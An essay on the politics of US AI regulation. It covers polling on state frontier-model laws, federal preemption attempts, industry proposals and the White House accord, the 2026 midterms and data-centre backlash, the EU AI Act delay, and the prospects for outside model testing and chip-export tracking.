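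Researchers don't seem to have asked American legislators what their voters think about AI. In the closest study, Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local officials in 2022 and again in 2023. Most officials supported government oversight of AI both times, and Republican officials moved to majority support between the two surveys. Many officials also felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. People in that position tend to rely on whoever can explain the subject, which in Culpepper's cases was the industry.

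### State laws and the attempts to override them

California and New York have passed safety laws for the most advanced AI models, while Republicans in Washington have tried several times to stop states from making such laws. The AI Policy Institute and the California Chamber of Commerce, which took opposite sides on the first of these bills, both polled Californians about it. The Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the big technology companies, commissioned a national Morning Consult poll on states' powers and published the results in *The New Political Costs of AI and Data Centers Emerge* (2026).

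| Measure | Support in polls | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | 59% to 70% in three AI Policy Institute polls; 28% in a Chamber of Commerce poll | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | 72% of Americans wanted independent testing, which the law leaves out (Gallup) | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | More than 80%, according to its supporters | Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weaker version in December 2025 |
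| Ten-year ban on state AI laws | 57% wanted states to be able to make AI laws, 24% did not (The Tech Oversight Project) | The US Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 |
| Pause on advanced AI and ban on superintelligence | 68% (Common Dreams) | Not law by December 2026 |

SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost over $100 million to train to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. State senator Scott Wiener's bill passed both houses by wide margins, though OpenAI, Google, Meta and some Democrats in Congress opposed it. Experts were divided, with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for the bill and Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li against it. Newsom vetoed it despite the polls, on the technical ground that it covered large models and ignored smaller ones used in risky settings. The Chamber of Commerce's low figure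 came from a question that described the bill in its opponents' terms, but even the higher figures don't show that many Californians would have remembered the veto at an election.

Newsom then asked a group of academics, including Li, for recommendations, and Wiener wrote SB 53 around them. The law makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't require audits. Anthropic backed both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to cut the fines and bring the text closer to California's. Both states have a law because the sponsors gave up some of the original bills' strict provisions, including one that the public likes.

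The ten-year ban on state AI laws began as a provision in President Trump's 2025 tax bill. Attorneys general from both parties objected, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it would leave the country with neither state rules nor a national policy, as CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports. Leicht thinks the tech right left the fight early because it saw that it would lose once people were paying attention. The fight is the best example so far of AI following Culpepper's pattern, though people were blocking a change, which is easier than securing one.

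A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed in December 2025. President Trump then signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and consider withholding grants from states that had them. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes objections from Florida's Republican governor and California's Democratic one. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and the agencies were slow to carry this one out. By January the Justice Department had set up a group to sue states, but National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) found several other parts of the plan stalled months later, including the Commerce Department's list of "onerous" laws.

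In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, revived preemption by proposing a three-year ban on state regulation of how AI is built. In return, large developers would have to let licensed auditors examine their records, staff and systems every six months, or pay up to $1 million per violation per day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the audit rules would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

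Public opinion gives little guidance on whether this is a fair trade. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 26% of voters wanted state governments to oversee AI, 24% wanted Congress to do it, and 28% wanted the industry itself to do it. Voters can also support state laws because Congress has not acted, yet still accept a good federal law in their place.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

At the start of September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The bill was popular with voters of both parties, but Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, opposed it even though he wants to slow AI down. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian countries might get ahead and because AI will bring great benefits. Legislators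 who didn't want a ban could therefore point to the head of an AI company who was frightened of AI and still opposed one.

Amodei had set out his own plan on 12 September. Each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting access to its work, similar to what an employee has. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he wanted companies to start voluntarily because laws take time.

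The White House accord followed on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an external auditor and a board committee to receive the reports. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out that nobody settled who would choose the auditors or what standards they would apply. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, complained that companies could still "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). A voter who heard that AI companies had agreed to independent audits might reasonably think the problem was being solved.

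In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates thought it was weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and the government would have had to convince a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk in order to block it. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

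In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, government power to block training or release, and perhaps a 60- to 90-day wait before a company could use a powerful new model to develop the next one. He now opposes broad preemption, as Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the eleven weeks since the first essay had brought no new laws and no real enforcement.

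#### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry gains control of its regulators. He argues that audits cost about the same whatever a company's size, so Anthropic can easily pay for them but a startup can't. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier.

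The thresholds in the main proposals address much of this. Obernolte and Trahan's draft puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's June 2026 framework applies only to developers who train models with more than $10^{25}$ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A startup that adapts somebody else's model for hospitals would be exempt from the draft's heaviest duties and from Anthropic's framework.

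Sacks has a better case about the auditors. He says that METR, the evaluation group Amodei suggested, has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Few people can test the most advanced models, and many of them have worked for the companies or taken money from the same donors, so a law that lets companies choose their auditors risks conflicts of interest. But this is a reason for Congress to license auditors and pay them from public funds, while Sacks wants no such framework. His charge could still work politically, because people who already think AI companies have too much influence over government, like those in the British focus groups, might well turn against a safety law if they believed Anthropic had written it.

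### What the midterms showed about salience

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and many of them had campaigned against the AI industry. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). A year earlier, the issue had ranked near the bottom of voters' concerns in most polls.

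The comparison exaggerates the change, though. The Associated Press and NORC asked people to name problems themselves when they found that only 3% mentioned technology, whereas voters in the exit poll were asked about the issue directly and could call any number of issues crucial. Roughly half of voters said cost of living and government corruption were crucial, a larger share than said the same of data centres, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026), which reports on a survey of about 80,000 voters. About four in ten named the economy as the country's top issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports similar results, but NBC and CBS both commissioned the larger survey too, so these results may come partly from the same interviews.

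Voters also had many other reasons to vote against Republicans. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, prices were high, and the war in Iran was unpopular. About four in ten voters said they wanted to express opposition to President Trump. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, opponents of local data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), written by the survey's researchers, reports that the link remained after allowing for party, ideology and demographic traits. The issue probably helped Democrats, but the survey doesn't prove it. Some people may have already decided to vote against the president, then turned against data centres because he was praising them.

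In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott called his state the future centre of AI development, then announced a pause on new data centre permits as the backlash grew. He still lost the election to a Democrat who said the pause existed in name only. Voters may have punished him for changing sides too late, or they may have had other reasons to replace him.

The Democrats' victory doesn't mean that voters trust them on AI, since a party can gain from anger about AI without persuading voters that its policy is right. In the AP-NORC poll taken before the election, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI. The Los Angeles Times reports that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped. On election day, voters again split over which party would do better.

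#### What the AI money bought

Two rival campaign networks, both funded largely by people in the technology industry, spent heavily on the elections. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which is unrelated to the polling firm of the same name, wants stricter rules. Anthropic gave about half of the $80 million that Public First's political committee had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

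NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that 41 of its 48 candidates (85%) won, with two races still undecided. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates (59%) won. These win rates are weak evidence of which side's money worked better, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Some of its winners may not support the policies its donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertising to help Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who supports state AI rules that its donors oppose.

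Its best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. It spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million for him, so the race is a poor example of money deciding an election. The victory also prompted such strong protests from OpenAI employees that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, won his race for the House with Public First's help.

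Leicht had predicted most of this in 2025. The cryptocurrency industry's campaign fund had frightened politicians into compliance because few of them or their voters cared about cryptocurrency, so they risked little by giving in. He expected the same method to fail for AI because defying the industry could win votes and the industry's opponents would raise their own money. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks mostly withdrew from general elections. Leading the Future may still benefit from its spending, because a group that wants to block laws needs only a few well-placed allies.

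### Why data centres came first

On the same day, voters in ten states passed 40 of 41 local measures to restrict data centres. Ohio had 21 of the 41. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that another tracker counted 33 restrictive measures passed or leading late that night, with about a dozen uncounted. The measures included outright bans, temporary freezes, limits on energy use and requests for officials to act. Over three months in 2025, residents had already blocked or delayed 20 projects in 11 states, according to figures in The Tech Oversight Project's newsletter.

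No state has stopped a company from training a model. The most obvious reason for the difference is that people can see a data centre, hear it and blame it for their electricity bill. When the August survey asked opponents for their reasons in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers. This counts against the common claim that people oppose data centres mainly because they distrust AI. But CBS found that people who think AI does more harm than good are more opposed to having a data centre nearby, so distrust of AI probably adds to the opposition even when people talk about water and noise.

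Local measures also avoid most of the steps at which a bill can be blocked. A town has power over land use and can put a yes-or-no question to residents, who decide it by majority vote. A rule about AI models has to get through committees, two chambers and a governor or president. A local ban needs no technical judgement, so voters don't depend on experts, and officials can't easily use experts' disagreements as an excuse for inaction.

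A company barred from building a data center in one county can build it in the next county or another country. Local votes have therefore given the public real power over where data centers are built, the part of AI that has the least to do with whether a model is safe.

### Congress and the European Union

When the new Congress meets in January, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to their 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join every Democrat to pass one. If President Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, which means about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, as well as every Democrat.

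Eleven bills from Obernolte and Trahan's package cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached a floor vote by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The strictest part, the FRONTIER Act, went to a different committee. Trahan is rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one and to require audits of companies whose AI helps build new AI. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. That would make the bill more popular with Democrats but leave it short of the Republican votes it needs. Meanwhile, more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus.

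The European Union passed a law more easily but had difficulty keeping it intact. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before most voters had heard of chatbots, and the EU adopted it in 2024. In July 2026, an amendment postponed most of the duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies had lobbied for more time, and the technical standards they were supposed to follow weren't ready.

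The EU's postponement did not cover its powers over the most advanced models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate them, keep them off the market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The EU gained these powers without a public campaign like the American one. This counts against the view that only an aroused public can produce strict rules, although the postponement fits Culpepper's view of what companies can achieve when few people are watching.

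### Two measures and three hurdles

Requiring outside testing of AI systems is a mild and popular policy, and tracking AI chips is a form of monitoring that few voters think about. Each is feasible only if governments would adopt it, enforce it and keep it in place.

#### Outside testing

Testing has a better chance of adoption than any other serious restriction on AI models. About seven in ten voters support it, and Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told a conference that large developers and safety advocates both support outside audits. The Trump administration has also considered something similar. In May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about hacking, one of the president's economic advisers compared a possible review of new models to the approval of medicines, according to National Law Review. The main obstacle is the president's preference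 for voluntary commitments. The second is the dispute over preemption, since a testing bill may fail over whether it should also override state AI laws.

Enforcement would be harder. Somebody has to decide which dangers to test for, what counts as a failure and what happens after one. Obernolte and Trahan would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department, $300 million over three years to oversee the system. An auditor chosen and paid by the company has a reason to be lenient. An agency that must first persuade a court that a catastrophe is imminent will rarely block anything.

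This is also where the gap between the public and experts would matter most. Similar shares of both groups want regulation, so the gap hardly affects whether a law passes. But the public worries much more about jobs, and experts are more reluctant to ban a technology. A test that experts designed would probably check whether a model can help with biological weapons or evade control. If a model passed and her employer bought it, a voter who had expected the test to protect her job might conclude that the law had failed.

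To last, the law would have to be extended past its three-year limit and survive at least one change of president. Once auditors are established and companies have adjusted their schedules, they may prefer to keep a federal system they know than return to many state laws. People tend to trust regulators more when their own party holds the presidency, so an independent board would be safer than an office under the president.

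#### Chip tracking

A few months ago, chip tracking looked like a typical subject for quiet politics. Most voters did not know who bought Nvidia's chips, and the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had successfully lobbied the president for permission to sell its H200 chip to China. In late October, the New York Times reported that Huang was close to a former executive of Megaspeed, a large customer in Singapore, and that American officials believed the former executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. Licensing records then showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had been shipped by then.

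The scandal helped chip controls more than any poll had. Members of both parties want to add versions of several chip bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the defence bill that Congress passes every year, and the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both support adding some restrictions. A measure attached to that bill doesn't need to win 60 Senate votes on its own. Nvidia has also announced that it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are. Some form of chip tracking for exports therefore seems to have a good chance of becoming law, perhaps a better one than outside testing, even though fewer voters support tracking and far fewer have thought about it.

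Enforcement is a weakness. According to Lau and colleagues, Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months over suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. The department says it followed proper procedure. Location checks, if they work, would give investigators better evidence, but an agency could still decide not to use it. After Huang resigned, the president pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate him, so officials know that the president takes an interest in the company.

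A statute would be harder to remove than the January chip rules, which the administration issued alone and could withdraw alone. But attention to Huang will fade, and Nvidia will still have a large stake in looser terms and know more about its chips than any official does. By Culpepper's reasoning, the company's best opportunity would come a year or two after the law passed, when officials were writing exemptions.

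The gap between voters and AI researchers matters little for export tracking, since most voters see it as a way to keep technology from China and no survey has asked researchers about it. Hardware security specialists' opinions matter more, because they could still discredit the location checks. The gap would matter if Congress tried to extend tracking to every advanced chip in the United States and used the register to enforce a ban on new open-weight models. Congress would then need AI researchers to help run the scheme, and most of them want advanced models to be open.
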